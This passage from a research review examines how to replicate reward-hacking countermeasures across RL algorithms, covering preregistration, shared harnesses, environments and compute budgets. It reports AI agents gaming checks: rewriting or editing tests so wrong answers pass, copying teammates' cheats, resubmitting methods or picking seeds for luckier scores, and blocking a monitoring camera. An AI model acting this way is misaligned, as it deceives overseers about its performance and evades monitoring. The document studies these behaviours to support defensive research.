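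That comparison had only one seed per arm, and preregistration doesn't make up for the lack of more seeds. In a separate test that checked every passing answer, final hack rates with the 0.5 reward were 21%, 1% and 8% across three seeds, so a single run could have made the reward look nearly harmless or quite bad. The −2.5 penalty eliminated hacking in all three seeds.

Li and colleagues also used the average advantage that hacks would receive at the start of a run to predict whether hacking would end below 2% or at 10% or above. Of 16 predictions recorded in advance, 13 were correct, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds. In a preregistered pilot, however, a checking rule that lowered this advantage further than the simpler rule did left more hacking, 48% compared with 31%. They concluded that the sign of the advantage is useful for prediction but its size can't be used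 to rank designs.

One of their comparisons, in the number puzzle, is close to a replication under RLOO because it removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The countermeasure still suppressed hacking in three seeds.

Preregistration is especially useful for a claim that something has little effect, because otherwise a researcher can decide what counts as little after seeing the results. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 problems. One arm used the original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. The other used about 105 extra tests per problem. Before collecting any pilot data, Zhang set the largest acceptable loss in accuracy on new problems at 1.5 percentage points. After 400 steps, with five seeds per arm, the loss was 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75.

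Zhang marks every claim as confirmatory or exploratory, a distinction that mattered in replication. An exploratory analysis found that training on the weak tests reduced improvement by 1.6 points on new problems that also had weak tests. The effect had the same direction in all five seeds but reversed in a second model family, where training on the weak tests increased improvement by 1.4 points. The preregistered criteria all held in that family, including the one for how closely rewarded errors during training tracked the results of a low-compute check made beforehand.

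Zhang had to revise the plan. The first quality check on the error labels failed because 8 of 24 verdicts depended on flaws in the tests, and its replacement failed on 6 of 20. Zhang published both failures and added a rule that any future check must have at least an 80% chance of passing if the labels are sound. Zhang also wrote three possible conclusions in advance, to be chosen between based on the share of programs that were actually wrong.

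Preregistered ablations take even less compute when they require no training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems that each had one faulty test. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Several experiments changed a single line. For example, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

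Before each experiment, Vaid committed the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a predicted range for each result. But most of the agents were new sessions of one model, so the large sample gives precise estimates for that model and much weaker evidence about others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the experiments are run, and if they accept it, the journal publishes the results whatever they are. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, favour this format for NLP. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that registered reports increased the publication of null results in psychology, and argues that early feedback becomes more valuable as compute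 gets more expensive.

Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration at two NeurIPS workshops. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* argued that researchers tend to leave out negative results, so other groups waste effort repeating them. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 full papers with results. For the next year, the workshop's site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* lists only three results papers, all from those ten. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere or never finished. Accepting a plan in advance removes one reason to withhold a negative result, but it doesn't ensure that the team completes the work.

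NeurIPS has since made its reproducibility challenge an official track. Under its rules (*MLRC 2026*), a paper must first be accepted by the journal TMLR, so reviewers see the results before they decide whether to accept it.

Review also takes time. The 2021 workshop took 33 days from the submission deadline to its decisions, three times as long as the 90-run grid of Qwen3-4B models would take on one four-GPU machine. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that ordinary preregistration needs only a third party willing to time-stamp a document, while registered reports need qualified reviewers. For a small team with short runs, a time-stamped plan is more practical than a registered report.

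### What a small team could register

Suppose a team has found that subtracting 1.5 points from detected hacks prevents hacking in Qwen3-4B under RLOO. The most threatening change is probably to GRPO, whose rescaling can cancel a small penalty on hard problems. If the original experiment had used GRPO with a large KL coefficient, the better test would be β = 0. The plan could fit on one page:

| Item | Registered rule |
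|---|---|
| Change | GRPO instead of RLOO, with hyperparameters already tuned with the loophole closed |
| Runs | Ten listed seeds with the penalty and the same ten without it |
| Failed run | The final model hacks in more than 10% of test answers, or solves fewer problems than the untrained model |
| Valid test | At least eight of the ten unpenalized runs hack |
| Claim survives | At most two penalized runs fail |
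| Claim fails | Five or more penalized runs fail |
| Inconclusive | Three or four penalized runs fail |
| Crashes | Rerun the same seed only after a logged hardware or software fault; if it crashes again, count it against the claim |

If the penalty's true failure rate is 10%, the claim survives this test 93% of the time, which satisfies Zhang's 80% rule. If the true rate is 50%, the claim survives about 5% of the time. A valid test in which the claim survives also gives p = 0.023 or less on Fisher's test. The test has a middle category because three or four failures in ten are consistent with a failure rate anywhere from under 10% to over 70%.

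The test takes 30 runs, including ten for tuning, and costs between $1,230 and $2,480 at the two GPU prices used earlier. Testing a change in β needs no new tuning, so it takes 20 runs and costs between $820 and $1,650. The team should register the test after tuning and before the first of the 20 remaining runs, and should write the sentence it will publish under each outcome.

Allowing reruns only after a logged fault, and only with the same seed, makes it harder for researchers to discard a run because it was starting to hack.

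### Limits

A preregistered ablation provides no evidence about untested settings. Even if the penalty still works under GRPO, it could fail at a higher learning rate. Zhang's result held in three model families, but every run used GRPO without a KL penalty, and in *Wrong the Same Way* changing the learning rate alone could change whether training increased hacking. A fixed outcome measure can also miss a side effect. Li and colleagues registered measures of hacking and correctness, which did not detect that some models' responses were growing much longer.

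Preregistering key ablations also suits confirmation better than exploration. A team still looking for a loophole that its model will discover has no precise prediction to register. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours on 325 runs under 33 training recipes and found, among other things, that moving from easy problems to hard ones makes hacking worse. Ten confirmatory runs could test that finding but would have been unlikely to uncover it. Lyu and colleagues' ten predictions likewise depended on the timing rule from their main runs.

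Researchers can also register a test they expect to pass or have already run in private. A critic could choose the setting instead. Waiting for the next model release addresses both problems, since nobody can have tried a model that isn't out yet, but it delays the work and tests a new model instead of a new algorithm.

Finally, a preregistered plan does little if nobody checks whether it was followed. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a project with time-stamped plans in a public repository and a script to enforce them. But nobody had connected the script to the project, and there is no evidence that it ever ran. Vaid will release the protocols for the agent experiments only with the published article, so readers can't compare the plans with the results until then.

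*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) used stricter rules for the last of its four studies. The researchers registered the plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and allowed themselves one change of graphics card and driver before the replication began. If they recorded any deviation, every claim would be reduced to "descriptive only". They recorded one, so they applied the rule and gave no verdict for that study.

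## Shared open training code and environments

Before a group can test a countermeasure under a second algorithm, someone has to implement and tune that algorithm and train a control arm. Groups working on similar problems often repeat this work. They can avoid much of the repetition by sharing a training harness, which is code that runs training, reward scoring and evaluation the same way for every method.

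### What sharing saves

Suppose ten groups each test a different countermeasure with the 90-run grid of three algorithms, three KL coefficients and five seeds. Each group already has one algorithm working, and adding each of the other two takes a researcher a week, which costs $3,000. The table uses the low GPU price.

| | Ten separate codebases | One shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a countermeasure | 450 | 450 |
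| Control runs | 450 | 45 |
| Tuning runs | 300 | 30 |
| GPU cost | $49,400 | $21,600 |
| Cost of implementing algorithms | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $109,400 | $27,600 |

Two thirds of the saving comes from engineering time. If every group spent a week learning the harness, the shared total would rise to $57,600, which is still about half the cost of working separately.

A shared harness saves more rewriting for some countermeasures than for others. A penalty on detected hacks changes only the reward, so the same code works under PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Gradient regularization changes the update, so someone has to check it against each algorithm's update. Dropping flagged responses takes more work than the penalty but less than regularization. GRPO and RLOO compare each response with others in its group, so the code has to specify whether dropped responses still count towards the average.

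### Pooled baselines

A pooled baseline is a set of control runs that several groups reuse. It makes each comparison more precise, but if the pooled runs came from a different version of the setup, a shift in the hack rate between versions will look like an effect of the countermeasure. With n_t runs of the countermeasure and n_c controls from another version, the variance of the measured effect is

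$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_c} + 2\tau^2$$

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and τ is the standard deviation of the shifts between versions. If a group trains its own controls, both arms share the same shift and the last term disappears.

Suppose σ is 40 points and the group has five runs with its countermeasure. If it also runs five controls of its own, the standard error is 25 points. Using fifty pooled controls instead reduces that to 19 points if nothing has changed between versions, but raises it to 34 if τ is 20 points. The pooled controls are better only if τ is below 12 points.

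Shifts of that size are plausible. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the share of unprotected runs that hacked was 40 percentage points lower on the easier problems, so controls from the wrong dataset could create an apparent effect of that size where none exists. Hardware and software can also change results, as Chavarro Polania found with a different GPU and Khatri and colleagues found with numerical precision.

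Golechha and colleagues compared three values of β, but their controls without loopholes all used β = 0.02. Comparing a model trained at β = 0 with these controls therefore mixes the effect of learning to hack with the effect of removing the KL penalty.

Sharing control runs also makes the errors in different papers correlated. When ten papers each compare five runs of their own with the same five controls, an unusually high rate of the unwanted behavior in those controls makes all ten countermeasures look better than they are. The correlation between any two of the papers' estimates is 0.5, and it falls to 0.09 with 50 shared controls.

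A group can check whether pooled runs are suitable controls by training a few new controls itself. If all 50 pooled runs hacked but two of three new ones did not, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.002, and the group should find out what changed before using the pool. Contributors should record the code version, hardware, dataset, number of steps and form of the KL penalty for each run, so that others can choose comparable controls.

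### 51 algorithms in one harness

Li's study, which found that the rankings of post-training algorithms reversed between small and large models, used a harness called OXRL. Li released it in March 2026 with 51 algorithms. The algorithms share code for model loading, data handling, multi-GPU training and evaluation, so adding another takes little more than a new loss function.

Li compared eight of the algorithms on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, using school mathematics problems. Including a separate test of 20 DPO variants and some ablations, the study took about 240 runs and 235 H100 GPU-hours, or about $705 at $3 an hour. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

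| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | Not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |
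| GSPO (online) | 19.9 | 39.6 | Not run | Not run |
| CISPO (online) | 0.2 | 5.2 | Not run | Not run |

The three online methods are forms of GRPO, in which the model writes new responses during training, while the others learn from fixed data. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO did best and SimPO was the worst of the fixed-data methods. At seven billion, SimPO did best and supervised fine-tuning barely improved on the untrained model.

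Part of that reversal occurs because the table's scores count an answer only if it has the expected format. With a more flexible parser, DPO ranks first at seven billion parameters and SimPO ranks fourth of five. Supervised fine-tuning still falls from first to last among these methods, so the ranking does change with size, but SimPO's rise to the top depends on formatting. The dip at three billion has a similar cause, since the untrained model scores 62.9% with the flexible parser instead of 10.7%.

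Li compared DPO with 19 variants, training each of the 20 versions with five seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. After correction for 19 comparisons, none of the variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. ORPO, the best variant, beat DPO by 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

This is weak evidence that the variants are equivalent. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If another variant's scores vary about as much, the standard power calculation shows that a difference must be at least 5.5 points for five seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so ORPO's gain could be real. The result does show that anyone who picked the best of 19 variants from a few runs could easily have reported a spurious improvement.

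The study provides little evidence about reward hacking, because Li measured accuracy, mainly in mathematics, and used only one model family. Li ran the online methods only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, since each of those runs needed two GPUs. Training took only about 176 GPU-hours in total, partly because the other methods use fixed data. Nine online runs on the smallest model took 54 of those GPU-hours, or six each, while the fixed-data methods took four to eight minutes per run at that size. A study of reward hacking needs online training, and 240 such runs would take about 1,440 GPU-hours even with a model that small.

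A common harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. All eight algorithms used the same learning rate. Models trained with CISPO did far worse than untrained ones, but Khatri and colleagues found their version of CISPO robust, so the likely cause is OXRL's implementation or settings. GSPO's score at 1.5 billion parameters comes from a checkpoint after one of three planned epochs, so shorter training may partly explain why it scored 18 points lower than SGRPO.

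### Different seeds, identical runs

Li also found that many runs with different seeds were identical. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order of the training data and uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another number, which OXRL didn't do. Methods that learn from fixed data had no other important source of randomness, so all their seeds usually produced the same model. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% with each of three seeds.

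Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods at that size. DPO then scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below its original score. SimPO's three new scores ranged from 36.85% to 41.09%, down from 43.44%. The order of the five methods stayed the same.

The reruns covered only the 1.5-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models. At seven billion, the methods that Li ran with two seeds still have a spread of exactly zero, so the reversal in the rankings appears to rest on one distinct run per method. The DPO comparison is also hard to interpret, because Li reports that 12 of the 20 variants had identical final losses across all five seeds, while the table of accuracies shows some spread for every variant.

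In a hacking experiment, this kind of fault could make almost no evidence look conclusive. If five copies of one run hack and five copies of another don't, Fisher's test gives p = 0.008, but the real comparison is one run against one, which gives p = 1. The fault would be harder to notice with online training, because sampling makes the runs differ even when they see the data in the same order. The measured spread would then look normal but leave out part of the variation.

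A harness can check that two seeds produce different first batches. Without this check, one missing line of code can affect every paper that uses the harness. Open code makes such a fault easier to find, though, and a single fix then corrects it for every later user.

### Switching algorithms in verl and TRL

General training libraries already contain most of the algorithms a replication needs. In verl, an open library for reinforcement learning on language models, the `adv_estimator` setting selects the method for calculating the advantage. The options include PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and ReMax, and users can register their own. Moving from GRPO to RLOO is therefore mainly a configuration change, while PPO also needs a value function with its own settings. Users can apply the KL penalty in either the reward or the loss.

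TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has a separate trainer for RLOO, described in *RLOO Trainer*, so switching to it means editing the training script. Variants of GRPO are easier to try. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows how to reproduce several published methods by changing only the GRPO trainer's settings.

The `scale_rewards` setting is especially useful for testing penalties because it can turn off GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Unsloth, a library that builds on TRL, lists it in its *Advanced RL Documentation*. With the division off, the advantage is almost exactly RLOO's, so a group worried that rescaling cancels its penalty can test this without changing trainers.

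Default settings differ between libraries, even for algorithms with the same name. The original GRPO averages the loss within each response, so a long response counts as much as a short one. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the library's examples instead average over all tokens, which gives a 1,000-token response ten times the weight of a 100-token one. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer also drops the original length scaling, and it sets the KL coefficient β to zero by default. Control runs from two libraries may therefore not be suitable to pool, even if both are labelled "GRPO, default settings".

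### Environments for reward hacking

An environment supplies the problems, the reward and the loophole. Four open releases cover different kinds of hacking:

- **Qwen3-4B environments.** Wong and colleagues published the coding, medical and biography environments described earlier.
- **The UK AI Security Institute's release.** Golechha and colleagues published coding environments, training data and model checkpoints from their study of emergent misalignment.
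- **Countdown-Code.** Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, turned an arithmetic puzzle into a small programming task with tests that the model can edit.
- **djinn.** EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with deliberately exploitable verifiers, the programs that check answers.

| Release | What it fixes | What users can vary | How to change the algorithm |
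|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B environments | Three loopholes and one tuned GRPO recipe | Loophole on or off, problem difficulty, monitor, penalty | Probably a setting for RLOO, since the code uses a modified copy of verl; more work for PPO |
| UK AI Security Institute | Three ways to cheat coding tests | Model, β, prompt, documents that teach the hacks | Users supply the training code; TRL is the suggested starting point |
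| Countdown-Code | One puzzle, two editable files and an exact check of the answer | Model, share of hacks in the fine-tuning data, penalty | Connect the reward to another trainer; the published runs used GRPO |
| djinn | About 750 problems, 26 exploits and a secure verifier | Exploits, hints, number of attempts | Depends on the user's training library |

None of these releases includes a published comparison of a countermeasure under several training algorithms. They make such a comparison easier to run, but each has its own obstacles.

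Two of the judges in Wong and colleagues' biography environment are Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. If Google withdraws or updates either model, new runs will no longer match old controls. The coding environment avoids this problem because it calculates the reward by running programs. The loophole in the biography environment is easy to switch off because it is only a doubled weight on detail in the reward.

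Golechha and colleagues did not release their training code because it is tied to internal infrastructure. They provide the hyperparameters and a step-by-step guide to repeating the work with TRL, and they expect the results to replicate easily. But their own version of DAPO generated responses with a model one update behind the one being trained, which the standard trainer may not do. Others can use the checkpoints to repeat evaluations without any training, but testing a countermeasure that acts during training still requires new training runs.

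Countdown-Code gives the cleanest measurements. The model must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the numbers or target or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A program can check the true answer exactly, so no judge is needed to label hacks.

Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking in this environment depends strongly on the model. When they trained eight models directly with GRPO, only two learned to hack. In another setup, they first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B then hacked in 96% of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did.

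The environment is well suited to testing whether GRPO's rescaling weakens penalties. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to as little as 0.25, while a failed attempt earned 0. Rescaling should cancel nearly all of that reduction in groups where every other response fails. The penalties still brought hacking below 20% under GRPO, presumably because many groups also contained honest solutions. Repeating the experiment on harder puzzles, with and without rescaling, would show how much the algorithm matters.

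EleutherAI's set has the widest range of exploits, but some models hack too rarely in it to provide a useful control arm for testing countermeasures. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt didn't ask for hacks, GPT-OSS-20B exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B less than 5%, so EleutherAI planned to continue with GPT-OSS.

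Some apparent hacks in those experiments were real attempts at a solution that contained bugs but passed incomplete tests. Groups that share an environment need to check for such cases before pooling their results, because the same mislabelling would appear in every group's data.

### Overfitting, shared faults and upkeep

If everyone uses the same environment, researchers may develop countermeasures that work only there. For example, a filter that rejects any program defining `run_tests()` would catch every hack in Wong and colleagues' coding environment but none in their medical one.

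*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, provides some evidence of this risk. In that study, AI agents used chat data to develop methods for training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The researchers then tried two of the methods on other datasets. Both worked for mathematics, but one failed for code. Another trial, at production scale, improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Testing on environments that nobody used during development would reveal such failures, so a shared harness should include several environments and keep at least one out of development.

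Agreement within one codebase is also weaker evidence than agreement across several, because a single fault can affect every result. In the earlier example, a countermeasure that works generally succeeds under a new algorithm 90% of the time, and a setup-specific one succeeds 30% of the time, so three independent successes multiply the odds that the countermeasure works generally by 27. If there is a 10% chance that the codebase has a fault that makes the countermeasure look successful under every algorithm, the three successes multiply the odds by only about 6.1. A fourth success in the same codebase raises that to 6.4, while a fourth success in a separate codebase with its own 10% risk raises it to about 15, so after a few algorithms, a second codebase adds more evidence than another algorithm in the first.

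Somebody also has to maintain the harness as models and libraries change. EleutherAI had trouble setting up one reinforcement learning package that supported both the Gemma and Qwen families. Fixing every library version keeps old baselines valid, but the harness eventually can't run new models unless its libraries are updated, which requires new baselines. The practical compromise is to publish numbered versions of the harness and repeat a small set of control runs for each.

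### AI agents and the cost of porting

AI coding agents weaken the economic case for a shared codebase, because they can do much of the work of porting an experiment to another algorithm or library. Golechha and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.6 with running most of their experiments and writing most of their code.

Two projects on automated alignment research have published their costs. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on compute and model fees to run nine agents for a total of 800 hours, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, whereas two of the researchers had closed 23% in seven days of tuning existing methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid about $4 an hour in model fees per agent, compared with $150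 an hour for human researchers. Their agents produced 1,601 training methods, each with a budget of about 30 minutes on one H200.

Neither project measured the cost of porting an algorithm, and people had already built the harness and evaluations for both. But porting a published algorithm is a better defined task than inventing a training method, so these results suggest that agents can port algorithms at low cost.

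Suppose an agent does the port in 40 hours at $4 an hour and a researcher spends a day, at $600, checking it. The port then costs $760 instead of $3,000. Ten tuning runs and five pairs cost about $820 at the low GPU price, so compute rises from about a fifth of the cost of adding an algorithm to about half. At the high GPU price, compute is about two thirds of the cost.

Checking is now a large part of the remaining work, and it is hard to skip. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research can produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A port can contain such an error, for example by slowing learning slightly, which makes the countermeasure look more effective than it is.

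Some checks have known answers. In the first section's example of one hack and 15 wrong programs, RLOO code should give the hack an advantage of exactly 3, and GRPO code about 3.87, or 3.75 if it divides by n − 1 for the standard deviation. The port should also order the data differently for different seeds, and reproduce an existing result with the loophole closed. These checks catch many of the possible errors, but a misconfigured experiment can pass them all. Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined two of their experimental conditions, and the mistake produced their most strikingly misaligned models.

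Agents can also distort results by rerunning experiments. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 methods for cheating, and 26 of them were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents tried many seeds and kept the best. An agent that ports an experiment should therefore receive a fixed list of seeds and be unable to replace a finished run. Chen and colleagues' harness also froze a description of each method before training, which is a form of automatic preregistration.

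Cheaper porting matters most for small experiments. If a run takes 580 GPU-hours, as in *R2-Write*, the same 20 runs cost about $40,000, and saving $2,240 on engineering makes little difference. Sharing control runs could save far more at that size, if the groups' setups are similar enough for the controls to be comparable.

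## Small research budgets and the case for a requirement

So far, replication across algorithms has been optional. A conference or funder could require it for any paper that proposes a countermeasure. Whether that would be reasonable depends partly on who could comply. At 12 GPU-hours per run, testing a countermeasure takes 10 runs in one setting, 90 across the full grid, and 360 across the grid with eight arms.

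### What groups can spend

The best-known figures on university compute are more than two years old. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small and recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still cites these figures.

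Compute budgets for published papers appear to be similar. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four GPUs. Surveyed authors reported a median project length of 123 days. Four H200s running throughout that period could complete about 980 of the 12-hour runs. If the GPUs are available only a quarter of the time and are older chips that take twice as long, the total falls to about 120. Development could use 100 of those, leaving enough for a 10-run comparison but not for the grid.

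Most of these researchers use machines that their university owns, so they wait in a queue for an extra run instead of paying for it. Some of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines. A professor at a liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs.

Public programmes offer much more. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from Britain's national research funder UKRI, describes a "Gateway" route that gives successful applicants up to 10,000 GPU-hours, enough for 833 runs, to use within three months. The review is light, access takes about a month, and UKRI allocates some awards partly at random. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists two larger routes, one for small and medium-sized organisations and one for priority areas such as fusion and medical research. The larger offered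 up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, but the UK government's *AI Open Access call* closed to applications in July 2026.

European academics can apply for 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over six months, according to IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025). A node usually contains several GPUs. A smaller, faster route offers 5,000 GPU-hours but is open only to industry (EuroHPC JU, *FAQs AI Factories*). Singapore's national centre instead charges for access, with rates starting at S$0.98 per H100-hour (NSCC Singapore, *Strategic Resource Allocation Policy, Pricing*). At that rate, 90 runs would cost about S$1,060.

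The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024, according to the National Science Foundation. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) describes start-up awards that take two weeks and need only a short project description, though their size is capped. The same number of GPU-hours may also complete fewer runs there than on H100s. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* equates the pilot's 29,000 GPUs and other hardware to roughly 5,000 H100s, so the average GPU does at most about a sixth of an H100's work.

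Safety fellowships have become a substantial source of compute. MATS, a 12-week research programme, gave each fellow $12,000 for compute in summer 2026. For winter 2027, it offers technical fellows up to $16,000 a month, or about $44,000 in total. Anthropic gives its safety fellows about $15,000 a month for four months.

The table converts these allowances into 12-GPU-hour runs. For allowances in dollars, the range comes from the high and low GPU prices used earlier.

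| Source of compute | Allowance | Runs | Largest design it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University project, cautious estimate | Four older GPUs, a quarter of the time | About 120 | 90 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | $12,000 | 145–290 | 90 |
| EuroHPC, fast route for industry | 5,000 GPU-hours | 417 | 360 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | Up to $44,000 | 530–1,070 | 360 |
| Anthropic fellowship | About $60,000 | 730–1,460 | 360 |
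| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | 833 | 360 |
| UK route for small and medium-sized organisations | 20,000 GPU-hours | 1,667 | 360 |
| EuroHPC science route, assuming four GPUs per node | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6,700–30,000 | 360 |

These totals have to cover development, tuning and fees for judge models as well as the final runs. A summer 2026 MATS fellow who used 100 runs in development would have between 45 and 190 left, so the grid would fit only if GPU prices were low. Researchers with enough money may still be unable to rent GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand GPUs of every type sold out in early 2026.

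A Gateway award covers only 17 runs of 580 GPU-hours each, the size used in *R2-Write*, and the largest MATS budget covers about 22. Only the largest public programmes could support a grid of 90 such runs.

Government safety institutes are harder to place in the table because their compute budgets don't appear to be public. The UK AI Security Institute's study of emergent misalignment included models with up to 120 billion parameters, so its researchers can clearly run experiments that most of the groups listed there could not.

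Access is also uneven. Researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time on shared national resources between 2014 and 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* The UK Gateway route requires the project lead to have a contract with an eligible organisation, which rules out many people who work alone.

### A reproduction with too little training

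One such person is Nathan Heath, an independent researcher whose *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* shows what can happen when compute is limited. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is a countermeasure to multi-step hacks. It trains an agent to consider only near-term reward, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a hack that would be rewarded only later. An overseer with more foresight rewards actions that will be useful in the long run.

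In the Camera Dropbox test, an agent in a four-by-four grid world can block the camera that monitors it and then score twice. In the original experiment, an agent trained with ordinary PPO had a hack rate of 91.5%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the rate was zero, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed these numbers from the original team's released data but did not repeat the full PPO training.

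The new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with classifiers that predict whether an action will lead to intended behaviour or a hack. This test is important because real overseers make mistakes. The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most configurations had a single seed, while the original results were averages over ten trials.

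Heath says that too little training may explain the result. An agent that has learned almost nothing can't carry out a multi-step hack. The most useful addition would be an agent trained with ordinary PPO for the same 1,536 steps. If that agent didn't hack either, the absence of hacking would not be evidence about the classifiers.

More seeds and settings would not have fixed this. Ninety runs of 1,536 steps take 138,000 steps in total, less than a seventh of one full-length run. A group could therefore meet a requirement for three algorithms, three KL coefficients and five seeds by making every run too short for hacking to appear. Any requirement would also need to specify that models must hack without the countermeasure and still learn the task with it.

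### Developers' experiments

AI developers have far more compute for experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the share of this spending that went to the final training of released models at three companies. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research, so not all of it was available for testing ideas. The estimates are also uncertain, and MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its video models.

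OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, $4.5 billion of it on work other than final runs. One ten-thousandth of that would pay for about 120 of the 90-run grids at the low GPU price. The same fraction of MiniMax's much smaller budget would pay for nearly three. Developers would also need larger models to answer their own questions, but they can clearly afford small-model replication.

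AI developers rarely publish enough about their training for others to replicate safety results under the same setup. This makes outside replication less informative, because a group that doesn't know the developer's algorithm has to predict a countermeasure's effect from results under other algorithms.

### The case for a requirement

A developer could adopt a countermeasure in its training process that works only in the original setup. Reference resets, for example, helped under GRPO but hardly at all under DPO. Readers of a paper that tested only GRPO could not have known this.

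A sensible developer would test a published countermeasure on its own models before relying on it, which makes a lack of replication less worrying. But such a test may use only a few runs, and it could miss that the countermeasure teaches models to hide their hacks. Smaller developers may also copy published methods instead of running their own experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier could save compute this way, although their three examples don't settle whether companies actually do.

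Reviewers can't check for this kind of fragility by reading a paper. Often they can't even tell how many GPUs were used, since Hao and colleagues found that only 16.5% of papers gave the number. Among 140 papers for which they had both a published number and the author's answer, 46% reported fewer GPUs than the author had used. Some authors explained that the extra GPUs had run experiments they left out of the paper, which could have included settings in which the method failed.

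Requiring more settings doesn't entirely solve selective reporting, because a group could keep adjusting each setting until the countermeasure worked. A rule that made authors list every run they started would address the problem more directly, with almost no extra work or compute. But it wouldn't show whether the result holds under another algorithm.

The best argument for a requirement may be about incentives. A careful group that tests a second algorithm spends weeks on it and risks finding a limitation that weakens its paper, while a less careful group publishes first with a cleaner result. If every group had to run the test, no group would be at a disadvantage for running it. Reviewers could partly remove this disadvantage without a rule by treating mixed results across algorithms as a strength.

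### The case against

A full-grid requirement would multiply the number of final runs by nine, which favours groups with more compute. This objection is weaker for a study with 12-hour runs, because the grid costs about $3,700 at the low GPU price, less than a MATS fellow's monthly stipend of $6,400. A lighter rule could accept a targeted sensitivity sweep or a preregistered key ablation instead, and shared training code would reduce the engineering work. But someone like Heath might still be unable to comply, and most universities would be unable to if each run took several hundred GPU-hours.

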